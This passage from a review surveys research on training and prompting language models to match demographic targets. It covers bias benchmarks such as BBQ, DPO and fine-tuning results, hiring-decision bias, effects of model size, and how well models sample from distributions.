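They suspect that the gender examples are of better quality or touch on other stereotypes. Alternatively, DPO may teach the model to decline more often, which would carry over to any subject. Counting "unknown" and anti-stereotypical answers separately for each of these models would test this. The result also depends on the model, since most of the training runs improved Llama-3.1-8B but nearly all made Qwen2.5-7B worse.

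Paraschou and colleagues found that transfer can be harmful. After they trained Llama on gender questions, its accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose from 69% to 80%, but its accuracy on those about physical appearance fell from 58% to 43%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the appearance questions fell from 89% to 78%. Qwen2.5-7B lost only two points, and the significance tests for that model look unreliable because one reported p-value is above 1.

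This damage did not show in the overall scores because accuracy on clear questions rose. On those about appearance, Llama improved from 68% to 88%. The model had probably started choosing a person more often, whether or not the text justified it.

### BiasDPO and its successor

DPO had reduced stereotypical answers in an earlier experiment. For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) wrote about 1,100 prompts with GPT-4's help, each with a biased and an unbiased response. One prompt tells the model to complete a sentence about a nurse with "he" or "she", and the accepted response explains that the gender cannot be determined.

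Training on these pairs raised the BBQ accuracy of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, from 50% to 65%. The best version used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that uses a squared-error loss. Allam picked that version by its BBQ score, so 65% is probably a little too high. The model's text was also less toxic in a general test, but its average toxicity score for texts about religious groups rose from 0.047 to 0.061.

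Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, built on this work with a much larger dataset. They expanded Allam's prompts to 10,000 and added 10,000 openings of social media comments, but only 999 unanswerable questions like those in BBQ. They compared IPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), using a small model to score each response for bias.

On ambiguous BBQ questions, Phi-2 correctly declined to answer 27.5% of the time before training, 28.2% after IPO and 31.2% after GRPO. Raising the GRPO group size from four responses to eight brought the figure to 37.8%. On Llama 3.2 3B, however, every training method lowered the BBQ score. Reddy and colleagues think the dataset had too few BBQ-like questions for Llama to learn from. That explanation fits the StereoSet results, where the training examples also differed from the test.

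### Two traits in one sentence

SFT can also beat DPO by a wide margin when each response is scored separately. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Atij Mahesh tested whether models would describe workers with both an agentic word, such as "confident", and a communal one, such as "caring". Stereotyped descriptions tend to use only agentic words for engineers and only communal words for nurses. A sentence passed if it contained at least one word from a list of ten agentic words and at least one from a list of ten communal words.

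Mahesh trained Llama-3.1-8B on 750 examples for SFT and 750 pairs for DPO, then had it complete sentences about occupations, such as one beginning "The nurse was". After SFT, 99.9% of the sentences passed, compared with about 4.5% after DPO.

The SFT examples came from 18 templates with slots for the required words, so the model only had to reproduce a pattern it had seen hundreds of times. It also reproduced the variety in the data, as the theory of cross-entropy training predicts: it used all 100 possible word pairs, and it used each of the 20 words about equally often.

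SFT's learning rate was also four times as high as DPO's. Mahesh gives no score for the untrained Llama, so even the direction of DPO's effect is uncertain. Three other untrained models never combined the two kinds of word, which suggests that 4.5% may be a small improvement.

The experiment doesn't establish Mahesh's conclusion that preference training cannot teach a requirement to include both traits. Every DPO pair favoured a sentence with both traits over one that lacked a trait, and the rejected example Mahesh gives contains only agentic words. Pairs like that raise the odds of a balanced sentence relative to a one-sided one, but they don't directly compare it with a sentence that has no trait words, and two thirds of the DPO model's sentences had none. A fairer test would add sentences without trait words to the rejected examples, or run SFT before DPO.

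None of the prompts in the experiment mentioned the requirement to use one word from each list. A prompt that did would be an obvious comparison, and it might well match SFT.

### Which test to use

If a reader could spot the bias in a single response, the test should score each response separately. Otherwise, it should compare the distribution of responses with a target.

For example, if a chatbot is asked which of two colleagues is less productive and picks the one who uses a wheelchair, when the text doesn't say, the mistake is clear from that one response. A prompt or training on similar questions can teach the model to answer that the text doesn't say. By contrast, a publisher who wants 21% of its fictional software developers to be women has to count them across many responses, and leaving their gender unspecified wouldn't meet that target.

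Detecting bias in hiring advice usually requires comparing responses for equivalent candidates, because a single salary figure can't show a pay gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more qualified than men but recommended lower pay for them, and that two debiasing prompts didn't help.

The same questions can sometimes test either which way a model leans or whether it declines to choose. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) removed the "unknown" option from BBQ and made models choose between two groups. This measures the lean, but it can't show whether a model would decline if it could.

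A general chatbot needs both tests, because training that improves individual responses can skew the overall shares. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added signatures to chat responses and simulated raters who favoured names associated with certain groups. DPO on these ratings raised the favoured group's share from about half to 96%, although no single signature was objectionable. Their method, which estimates the raters' bias separately from response quality, removed 81% to 95% of the shift. It can also aim for a stated share, such as an even split.

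## What carries over to stories, new occupations and other tasks

Few people ask a language model "What is the gender of the nurse?", so a method that corrects the answer is useful mainly if it also changes what the model does in other tasks, such as writing a story about a nurse. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, much of the improvement from training carried over to new occupations, but training had almost no effect on gender in stories.

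### Stories about a day at work

Jiang and colleagues gave their four models requests such as "Write a short story about a day in the life of a [occupation]", which don't mention gender. For sentiment, they asked for a story "that reflects a specific emotional tone". They left out race because they considered it inappropriate to include in the stories. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, labelled the gender or sentiment of each story. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE), averaged over the four models.

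| Method | Gender, real | Gender, even | Sentiment, even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Implicit prompt | 0.39 | – | – |
| Explicit prompt | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| IFT | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Steering token | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

An error of 0.34 against an even target corresponds to a typical split of 84–16. Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) had cut this error to 0.07 in the short answers, but it made little difference in the stories. All 48 gender scores that the three training methods produced for stories, across the models and datasets, are within 0.06 of the zero-shot score. The collapse caused by direct preference optimisation (DPO) also disappeared in the stories, where its error on even gender targets was between 0.28 and 0.36, compared with 0.500 on every such target in the short answers.

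The implicit prompt, which asks the model to follow real-world statistics, raised the error in all eight tests. Llama-3.1-8B's error reached 0.46 on the UK occupations and 0.45 on the US ones. The model may have written about women in nearly every occupation, or many of its stories may have had no clear gender. If such stories count towards neither group, a model that wrote only those would have an error of 0.50 against any target. Exaggerating the majority gender is an unlikely explanation for scores this high, because a model that always chose the majority would have an error equal to the average minority share.

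Sentiment was easier to control. The steering-token method had the lowest error on all four models. The explicit prompt also helped on all four, although in the short answers it had made three of them give nearly the same sentiment every time. IFT and DPO changed the sentiment scores by at most 0.03.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts, but length can't be the whole explanation, since the sentiment stories are long too. The wording of the requests may matter more. The sentiment request mentions an emotional tone, so the model has to choose one, while the gender request lets the model indicate gender incidentally, perhaps by naming the nurse Sarah. Asking for a story about "a nurse of a specific gender" would make the two tests more comparable.

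### Training on questions or on stories

It is unclear whether Jiang and colleagues trained separate models for the story test. They list preference datasets for both short answers and stories among their contributions, which suggests that they did. But in the appendix they describe the story test as a check on whether the corrected distribution persists in open-ended text, which suggests that they reused the models trained on short answers. Their table of datasets also has only six entries, one for each combination of attribute, country and target.

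If the models were trained only on short answers, the training did not transfer to stories, and training on stories might still work. If they were trained on stories, none of the three methods could control gender in longer texts with these settings.

IFT might fail even with stories as training data. A one-word answer conveys little besides gender, but in a 300-token story, a single name or pronoun may determine the character's gender. If the loss averages over all the tokens, that word gets about 1/300 of the weight.

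The steering-token method doesn't have this problem, because its KL loss applies directly to the steering token, however long the story is. If the model had been trained on stories, its gender error should have fallen unless the text didn't match the token. A model trained on short answers may have learned to put "0" before the word "male" without learning to put it before a story about a man. It is therefore more likely that the model was trained on short answers.

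### Errors by the judge

The judge's labels may contain mistakes. Jiang and colleagues answered "no" to the checklist question about using human annotators, so they probably didn't compare these labels with those of human readers.

Random mislabelling would make the stories look more balanced than they are. If the judge mislabels the gender in a random share e of the stories, the measured distance from an even split is the true distance times (1 − 2e). With 5% of labels swapped, a true split of 88–12 would look like 84–16. Random mislabelling therefore can't explain the high errors on even targets.

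Stories without a clear gender could raise the error. A "day in the life" story may well use the first person and never reveal the narrator's gender. If 20 stories in 100 had no clear gender and the other 80 split evenly, the error would be 0.10 if the shares were calculated from all 100 stories, but zero if they were calculated from the 80. Jiang and colleagues don't say which total they used.

Classifying a stereotype as harmful also seems to do little to stop a model from writing it. In the StereoTales study, Giskard, a company that tests AI models, found that every model wrote stories containing associations that the same model classified as harmful. The stereotypes also changed with the language of the prompt, so a correction that works in English may not work in other languages.

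### New occupations

To check whether the models had only memorised the proportions in their training data, Jiang and colleagues used the 14 US occupations to test the models trained on the 25 UK ones. The table compares their average errors with those of the models trained on the US occupations. Without training, the errors were 0.181 on the real-world target and 0.308 on the even one.

| Method | Real, UK-trained | Real, US-trained | Even, UK-trained | Even, US-trained |
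|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFT | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.132 | 0.067 |
| DPO | 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Steering token | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.070 |

The paper's caption describes the test data as British, but the scores don't match the earlier scores for the UK occupations, so the main text's description is probably correct.

The steering-token method transferred well, beating the zero-shot baseline on the real-world target for all four models. On the same target, IFT had a lower error than the baseline for both Llama models but a higher one for both Qwen models.

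Surprisingly, IFT and the steering-token method did better on the real-world US target after training on UK occupations than after training on US ones. This may be because they trained for longer on the UK dataset, which is larger and takes IFT about 3,100 training steps instead of 1,750.

IFT's error on the even target doubled when the occupations were new, although the correct answer is 50–50 for every occupation. The models had apparently learned some corrections for particular occupations as well as a general rule. The error was still less than half the zero-shot error.

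It is uncertain how new the US occupations were. Jiang and colleagues count 39 distinct roles, so no title is on both lists, but different titles can describe much the same work. For instance, a British category for building trades would cover many of the jobs in the US category "construction and extraction".

A model could also do well on new occupations without learning anything about individual ones. Untrained models tend to exaggerate real imbalances, so reducing every imbalance would help in most cases. Correcting the split for software developers from 92–8 to 79–21, for example, roughly halves the log-odds. A baseline that applied the same cut to every occupation would show how much of the transfer this explains.

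### Decoding settings

Jiang and colleagues also varied the temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They report that the steering-token method had the lowest error at every setting on all the datasets except the real-world US one, where it had no advantage over IFT at the standard settings either.

Much of this stability probably comes from drawing the steering token in a separate step. If the decoding settings apply only to the text after the token, they can't change the odds of the draw. If they also applied to the draw, a temperature of 0.5 would turn a correct 79–21 split into 93–7.

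An ordinary fine-tuned model doesn't have this protection. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that narrowly misses an even target, at 55–45, would give the more common answer about 88% of the time. Anyone who trains a model to meet a target therefore also needs to keep the decoding settings fixed.

### General ability

Training could also damage unrelated skills. Jiang and colleagues tested for this in the two Qwen models after training on the real-world UK target. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

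| Model | Method | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zero-shot | 26.9 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| | IFT | 27.6 | 81.7 | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| | DPO | 27.6 | 81.7 | 58.4 | 66.3 |
| | Steering token | 26.9 | 81.1 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Zero-shot | 28.8 | 62.3 | 54.0 | 42.9 |
| | IFT | 27.8 | 61.6 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| | DPO | 28.0 | 61.9 | 57.0 | 41.3 |
| | Steering token | 27.5 | 62.3 | 56.0 | 42.2 |

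The MMLU scores are almost useless for detecting a loss of knowledge, because even the untrained models score barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Something probably went wrong with the prompts or the scoring, since Arabi and colleagues measured 58.4% for an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The other benchmarks are more informative. Maths scores changed by less than one point, and TruthfulQA scores moved in both directions. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, all six models scored lower after training, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so any one of these drops could be due to chance, but the fact that all six scores fell suggests a small loss.

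The low learning rate may explain why the damage was so small. Arabi and colleagues saw much greater damage with a more aggressive form of cross-entropy training. Jiang and colleagues report no scores for the models trained on even targets, so it is unknown whether DPO's collapse affected other abilities.

### Combinations of traits

A model can match the target for every trait separately and still combine the traits wrongly. For example, if the targets for 100 stories about software developers are 21 women and 50 senior developers, a model could meet both while making every woman junior.

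*Beyond Marginal Distributions* looks for this kind of failure in survey answers. It compares two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One is a persona prompt telling the model to answer as a member of the group. The other is OpinionGPT, a set of low-rank adapters trained on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. Both versions answered each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

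Fine-tuning matched the real share of each answer slightly better than persona prompts did, with an average distance of 0.198 compared with 0.219 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persona prompts were also more likely to produce the same answer every time. Depending on the group, they did so on 6 to 17 questions, compared with at most 7 for the fine-tuned versions.

The paper then tests whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in the real survey. For example, if groups that value family more also tend to respect authority more, those two questions have a positive correlation across the ten groups. The paper calculates this correlation for every pair of the 175 questions with ordered answers, then correlates the resulting pattern with the survey's. A score of 1 would mean the two patterns are the same.

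| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Real answers, randomly shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the real respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Persona prompts did better here, but both methods failed. A correlation of 0.158 accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may do worse because each group has its own adapter, so nothing keeps the groups consistent with one another.

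Phi-3-mini's sensitivity to format may account for part of the failure. Reversing the order of the options moved its average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift as large as its distance from the real answers. Reversing the order in half of the samples reduced this effect. OpinionGPT was also trained on forum posts rather than on answers mixed in target proportions, so this is not a direct test of IFT as a debiasing method.

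In principle, a trainer could set a target for each combination of traits instead of each trait, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two genders, five racial groups and three moods make 30 combinations, so 100 answers would contain only about three of each. Jiang and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

### Hiring decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, tested how models choose between job candidates, a very different task from describing a worker. They studied 29 models, 20 of them instruction-tuned and 9 only pretrained, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment.

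The researchers generated 100 résumés per occupation and made eight copies of each, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not disabled. Each model then chose one candidate from each of 70,800 pairs in which the two candidates had different qualifications. A regression separated the effect of the candidates' demographic details from the effect of their qualifications.

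The instruction-tuned models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, so a woman would win about 53% of such pairings. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more. The comparison with humans is rough, because the employers were responding to applications, whereas the models had to pick one of two candidates.

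Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. The table shows how much each detail changed the log-odds that the model would choose a candidate.

| Detail | Base | Instruction-tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
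| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grade average (one standard deviation higher) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |

Post-training amplified all three demographic effects, but it also amplified the effects of qualifications. The base models chose almost at random, so they could not discriminate much. Relative to the effect of work experience, the effects of gender and race grew only slightly, and the effect of disability shrank. For the candidates, though, the increase in absolute effects matters more than these relative changes.

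The size of the effects also depends on the résumé. For candidates with no work experience, the instruction-tuned models' penalty for disability rose from 0.07 to 0.12, and the advantage for women shrank from 0.14 to 0.10.

Wang and colleagues suggest that disability is represented differently in the training data. In the safety part of the data for OLMo 3, 4.6% of examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples in favour of equal standing are 34% less common for disability than for gender. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model on more balanced data.

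The study covers ordinary post-training, not methods for meeting a demographic target, but it shows that further training can change how much a trait affects decisions. Jiang and colleagues did not test their trained models on decisions about people.

### Attributed expertise

A model's answers could also look fair while its internal processing differs by group. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such differences in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

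They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from novices. They used the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a direction representing expertise. They then asked the models work-related questions from 20 professions, added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the activations lay along that direction. They also measured the reading level of the answers.

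The expertise score rose when users said they worked in the relevant profession, but it also varied with details that have no bearing on expertise. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but it varied with income.

Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged. It also introduced a consistent gap in reading level between self-described high-income and low-income users.

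The evidence on race and gender is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. One of the paper's captions reports no significant differences by race or gender. Expertise scores also did not differ significantly by race or gender in a second experiment, in which the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Gemma-2-9B's scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged from 67.0 to 67.3.

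In the hiring experiment, pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along the direction towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. But the direction may not represent expertise in every setting, because Llama-3-8B often gave rejected candidates higher scores than accepted ones.

Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender, and conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. But their hiring test may have been too small to detect any differences. With 111 résumés per group, the confidence intervals extend four to nine points either side of each rate, so the test could easily miss an advantage as small as the one Wang and colleagues found for women.

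## How the failures change with model size

Nearly all the experiments that train a model toward a demographic target use models with one to eight billion weights, while most people use far larger ones. Size could affect whether a model can recall the right statistic, whether it follows an instruction to match that statistic, and whether its answers then vary in the right proportions. Larger models generally recall more facts and follow instructions better, but there is little sign that they are better at varying their answers. A prompt that only states a target will therefore probably keep failing as models grow.

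### Method by method

Jiang and colleagues tested a small and a large model from each of two families. The table shows the number of tests in which each method lowered a model's error compared with no intervention.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit prompt | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| Explicit prompt | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 9 of 24 |
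| IFT | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 20 of 24 |
| DPO | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 24 |
| Steering token | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 23 of 24 |

All four failures of instruction fine-tuning (IFT) occurred with the larger models. On real-world gender targets, IFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.132 to 0.144 for the UK occupations and from 0.130 to 0.247 for the US occupations. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's error from 0.131 to 0.147 on the real-world US target and from 0.159 to 0.236 on sentiment.

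The apparent weakness of larger models is mostly a result of their better starting point. After IFT, Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 0.147 on the real-world US target and Llama-3.2-1B had 0.237, so the model that "failed" was much closer to the workforce. On sentiment, the two finished almost level, at 0.236 and 0.231. Only Qwen2.5-7B did far worse than its smaller relative, with 0.247 compared with 0.153.

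The effect of explicit prompts does not vary consistently with model size. They helped the small Qwen model more often than the large one, but the reverse was true for Llama. Some gains were substantial. Llama-3.1-8B's error on the even gender targets fell from 0.342 to 0.203 for the UK and from 0.356 to 0.237 for the US, while the same prompts made Llama-3.2-1B worse on both.

Implicit prompts raised the error every time, by 0.019 to 0.179. The increase was usually greater in the larger model of each pair. In the story test, for instance, asking for real-world statistics raised Llama-3.1-8B's error by 0.18 on the UK occupations and 0.22 on the US ones, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for Llama-3.2-1B.

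Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scored 0.500 on every even gender target at both model sizes. Where there were more than two options, the larger model finished further from the target in all four comparisons. In the Qwen family, its error was 0.264 on race and 0.364 on sentiment, against 0.175 and 0.270 for the smaller model. In the Llama family, its error was 0.227 on race and 0.394 on sentiment, against 0.203 and 0.314 for the smaller model.

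The steering-token method depended least on size. Its average error was 0.082 and 0.085 for the small and large Qwen models, and 0.103 and 0.116 for the Llama models. It failed only on sentiment with Llama-3.1-8B, where the untrained model was already fairly close to the target.

### The zero-shot baseline

Averaged over the six datasets, zero-shot error rises with model size in the Qwen family and falls in the Llama family. Most of this difference disappears when the average is split by type of target.

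| Target | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, real | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.318 | 0.139 |
| Gender, even | 0.276 | 0.307 | 0.295 | 0.349 |
| Race, even | 0.255 | 0.319 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| Sentiment, even | 0.287 | 0.405 | 0.269 | 0.159 |
| All six datasets | 0.238 | 0.267 | 0.280 | 0.222 |

In both families, the larger model is closer to the real workforce and further from an even split. This also holds for the UK and US occupations separately, although one of the differences is only 0.006. Both results could arise because the larger model's answers depend more on the occupation, with more men among electricians and more women among nurses.

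The Llama average falls mainly because Llama-3.2-1B starts so far from the real workforce. Its error against an even split is also about 0.3, so it is not even-handed and must often favour the gender that is in the minority in an occupation. For example, if women are 80% of an occupation's workers and a model makes them 20%, it misses the even target by 0.30 and the real one by 0.60.

The pattern does not hold for every measure. In stories, the larger model was again further from an even split in all four comparisons, but in three of them it was also further from the real workforce. Llama's average zero-shot gender error rises with size, from 0.20 to 0.27, when measured by the probabilities of "Male" and "Female" at the first generated token. The sampled answers support the opposite conclusion about Llama and deserve more weight.

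### Why two sizes are not enough

Comparing only two model sizes can't show whether a difference reflects a steady trend or a quirk of those two models. The Llama comparison also mixes releases, using version 3.2 at one billion parameters and version 3.1 at eight billion, so any difference in how Meta built the two versions would look like an effect of size.

Counting datasets makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. If the four IFT failures had landed at random among the 24 tests, all four would have fallen on the larger models about 5% of the time:

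(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.047

That would be moderately persuasive if the tests were independent, but the six tests on each model share the same starting weights. Two of the failures are increases of less than 0.02, which a different random seed could reverse. With only two model families, there is a one in two chance that both would show the same trend by luck.

Jiang and colleagues also used the same learning rate and low-rank adaptation rank for all four models. If those settings suited the small models better, the resulting difference would look like an effect of size.

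### Knowing the statistic

Comparing the two kinds of prompt shows roughly how much a model gains from being told the percentages. On the two real-world gender targets, stating the percentages instead of implying them lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average error from 0.27 to 0.14. It made little difference for the two larger models, with errors of 0.23 and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.25 and 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.2-1B's error stayed at 0.35.

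One reading is that Qwen2.5-1.5B lacked the statistics but could use them when the prompt supplied them, while Llama-3.2-1B couldn't use them at all. The larger models had probably already learned which gender was in the majority, and they named it too often under both prompts. With the percentages in the prompt, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.209 and 0.220 on the UK occupations and 0.231 and 0.229 on the US ones, as they would be if both models always named the majority gender.

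Shrestha and Srinivasan measured untrained models over a wider range of sizes, using the likelihood of prepared sentences about workers. They found that size had almost no effect on the KL divergence from the real-world target. For Llama, the divergence was 0.123 at 3 billion weights and 0.118 at both 8 and 70 billion. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.117 at 7 billion and 0.116 at 72 billion. The larger models were, however, much better at predicting ordinary text.

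The test could easily miss a real increase in what larger models know about the workforce. The measure probably shrinks gender differences, and every model scored close to 50–50 for every kind of occupation. A model measured at exactly 50–50 gets the same divergence from the labour statistics whatever its size.

### Following the instruction

Larger models are better at following instructions in general. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, Jiang and colleagues measured 67.6 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 42.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

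Greater model size also helps prompting when a single response can satisfy the instruction. Xu and colleagues tested four debiasing prompts and three training methods on five sizes of Qwen2.5. The average Bias-Free Score rose steadily with size for the prompts and stayed roughly level for the trained models. Scores also varied much more among the prompts than among the training methods, so a large model with a poorly chosen prompt may not benefit. Xu and colleagues adapted one of the four, the step-by-step prompt, from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*.

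They suggest that larger models use prompts better because they have more knowledge and stronger reasoning, while the results of training depend more on the quality and coverage of the data. That is plausible, but two of the three training methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO, changed Qwen2.5-7B's score on the BBQ questions by less than one point. Methods with so little effect mostly reproduce the untrained model's score, so the level line may be weak evidence of what better training would do for larger models.

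A model can pass this test by declining to answer every time, but matching a 79–21 target requires different replies to the same request, so being better at following instructions may not help. This is consistent with the sentiment results, where the three larger models lost almost all variety when the prompt asked for an even three-way split. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, kept some variety, and its error was still higher than with no prompt.

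### Sampling from a known distribution

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested sampling on its own, using simple targets such as a random digit or a number from a bell curve. They asked for one answer per call and tested whether the answers could plausibly have come from the target distribution. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed on all three main targets, although their written reasoning described the distribution correctly.

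The paper reports p-values, which measure how unlikely the answers would be from a perfect sampler. With many samples, even a modest miss gives a tiny p-value, so it is more useful to convert them into distances. For the bell curve, assuming the 1,024 samples that the paper uses for its plots, the largest gap between the observed and target cumulative shares was about 0.36 for Qwen3-8B and 0.34 for Qwen3-32B, so four times as many weights made very little difference. Gemini 3.0 Pro did better, at about 0.22, but its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than either Qwen model, at about 0.46.

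Newer Gemini models failed a more practical version of the test. Gu and colleagues told each model to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 calls, each server should have been chosen about 25% of the time. The least inspected server was chosen 3.4% of the time by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.1% of the time by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models are no longer the strongest available, and the leading models of late 2026 may sample better.

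Post-training again seems to matter more than size. When Gu and colleagues turned off written reasoning and asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put about 66% of its probability on one digit, whereas its base model put no more than 14% on any digit. Option order also mattered. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to choose "up", but moving "up" and "down" to the front shifted the preference to "left" and "right". A prompt that always lists "male" before "female" could therefore add its own skew.

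In Jang and colleagues' results for Llama, the larger model was better at laying out a target distribution in one response but worse at sampling from it across separate calls. With one answer per call, the average total variation distance (TV) was 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the larger model was closer to total collapse. When the prompt asked for 20 answers at once, the larger model matched the targets almost exactly, while the smaller one missed by up to 0.10. These are again two different releases, so the differences may not be due to size alone.

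Arabi and colleagues found that larger models did no better on unfamiliar distributions, such as the highest roll among several dice. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B had an excess TV (the error beyond that of a perfect sampler) of 0.59. Four larger Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, scored between 0.63 and 0.72.

On easier prompts, which listed at most six options with their probabilities, the larger model did better. Llama-3.1-8B had an excess TV of 0.23 when drawing balls from an urn and 0.10 on survey answers, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. These prompts are much closer to a stated gender target, so this result is evidence that size can help. But the two models come from different families, and training helped far more than switching to the larger model, lowering Qwen2.5-1.5B's excess TV to 0.04 and 0.03.

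### Supplying the randomness

Model size makes a large difference when the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues included a random number between 0 and 1 in each request and told the model to use it to produce a sample. To choose between seven colours, for example, a model can divide the range into seven equal parts and name the colour whose part contains the number, which requires arithmetic but no random choice.

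| Qwen3 size (weights) | p-value, random digit | p-value, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant departure from the target. Qwen3 models passed the random-digit test with 4 billion or more weights, and the bell-curve test, which requires a harder calculation, with 8 billion or more. The four larger models all had a p-value of 0.23, which suggests that they converted the same random numbers into the same digits, as they should if they make no mistakes.

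Misaki and Akiba's random-string prompt has a similar requirement. It also worked for Qwen3-8B but made results worse on some targets with smaller Qwen3 models. In both cases, the small models seem to have failed at the intermediate steps, which larger models can do.

Giving the model random numbers might also help it meet demographic targets. A program could attach a random number to every request without reading the request or knowing the right share, whereas a program that drew the gender itself would need to do both. The model would then have to notice that an electrician's gender is unspecified, recall that most electricians are men and use the number to decide. Gu and colleagues successfully tested supplied numbers on a choice of the same form, between four directions with unequal probabilities, but they did not test demographic groups. A story with several characters would need several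 numbers.

Letting the model run code isn't always reliable. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Gemini models wrote a suitable program, but it returned the same result each time, apparently because the environment that ran it always started from the same random seed. Telling the model to seed the generator from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow that instruction.

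### Training larger models

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's original associations still affect its outputs after IFT. On occupations that were not in the training data, the larger fine-tuned model of each family was closer to the real-world target (0.158 against 0.187 for Qwen, and 0.109 against 0.147 for Llama) and further from the even target (0.189 against 0.154, and 0.101 against 0.085). The models differ in the same direction before IFT. IFT may leave some of the original associations in place, and these are closer to the real workforce in larger models.

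Shrestha and Srinivasan's training reduced the divergence from the real-world target by 54% for Llama-3.2-3B and 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model needed 11 passes over the data, compared with 24 for the smaller one, and lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. However, they compressed only the larger model's weights to four bits to save memory, so the models differed in more than size. Among their older BERT-type models, the largest lost the most predictive ability when trained toward an even target.

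These two studies are the main tests of training toward gender targets for occupations, and the largest model trained in each has 8 billion weights. Shrestha and Srinivasan also measured 70- and 72-billion-weight models but did not train them, citing limited resources.

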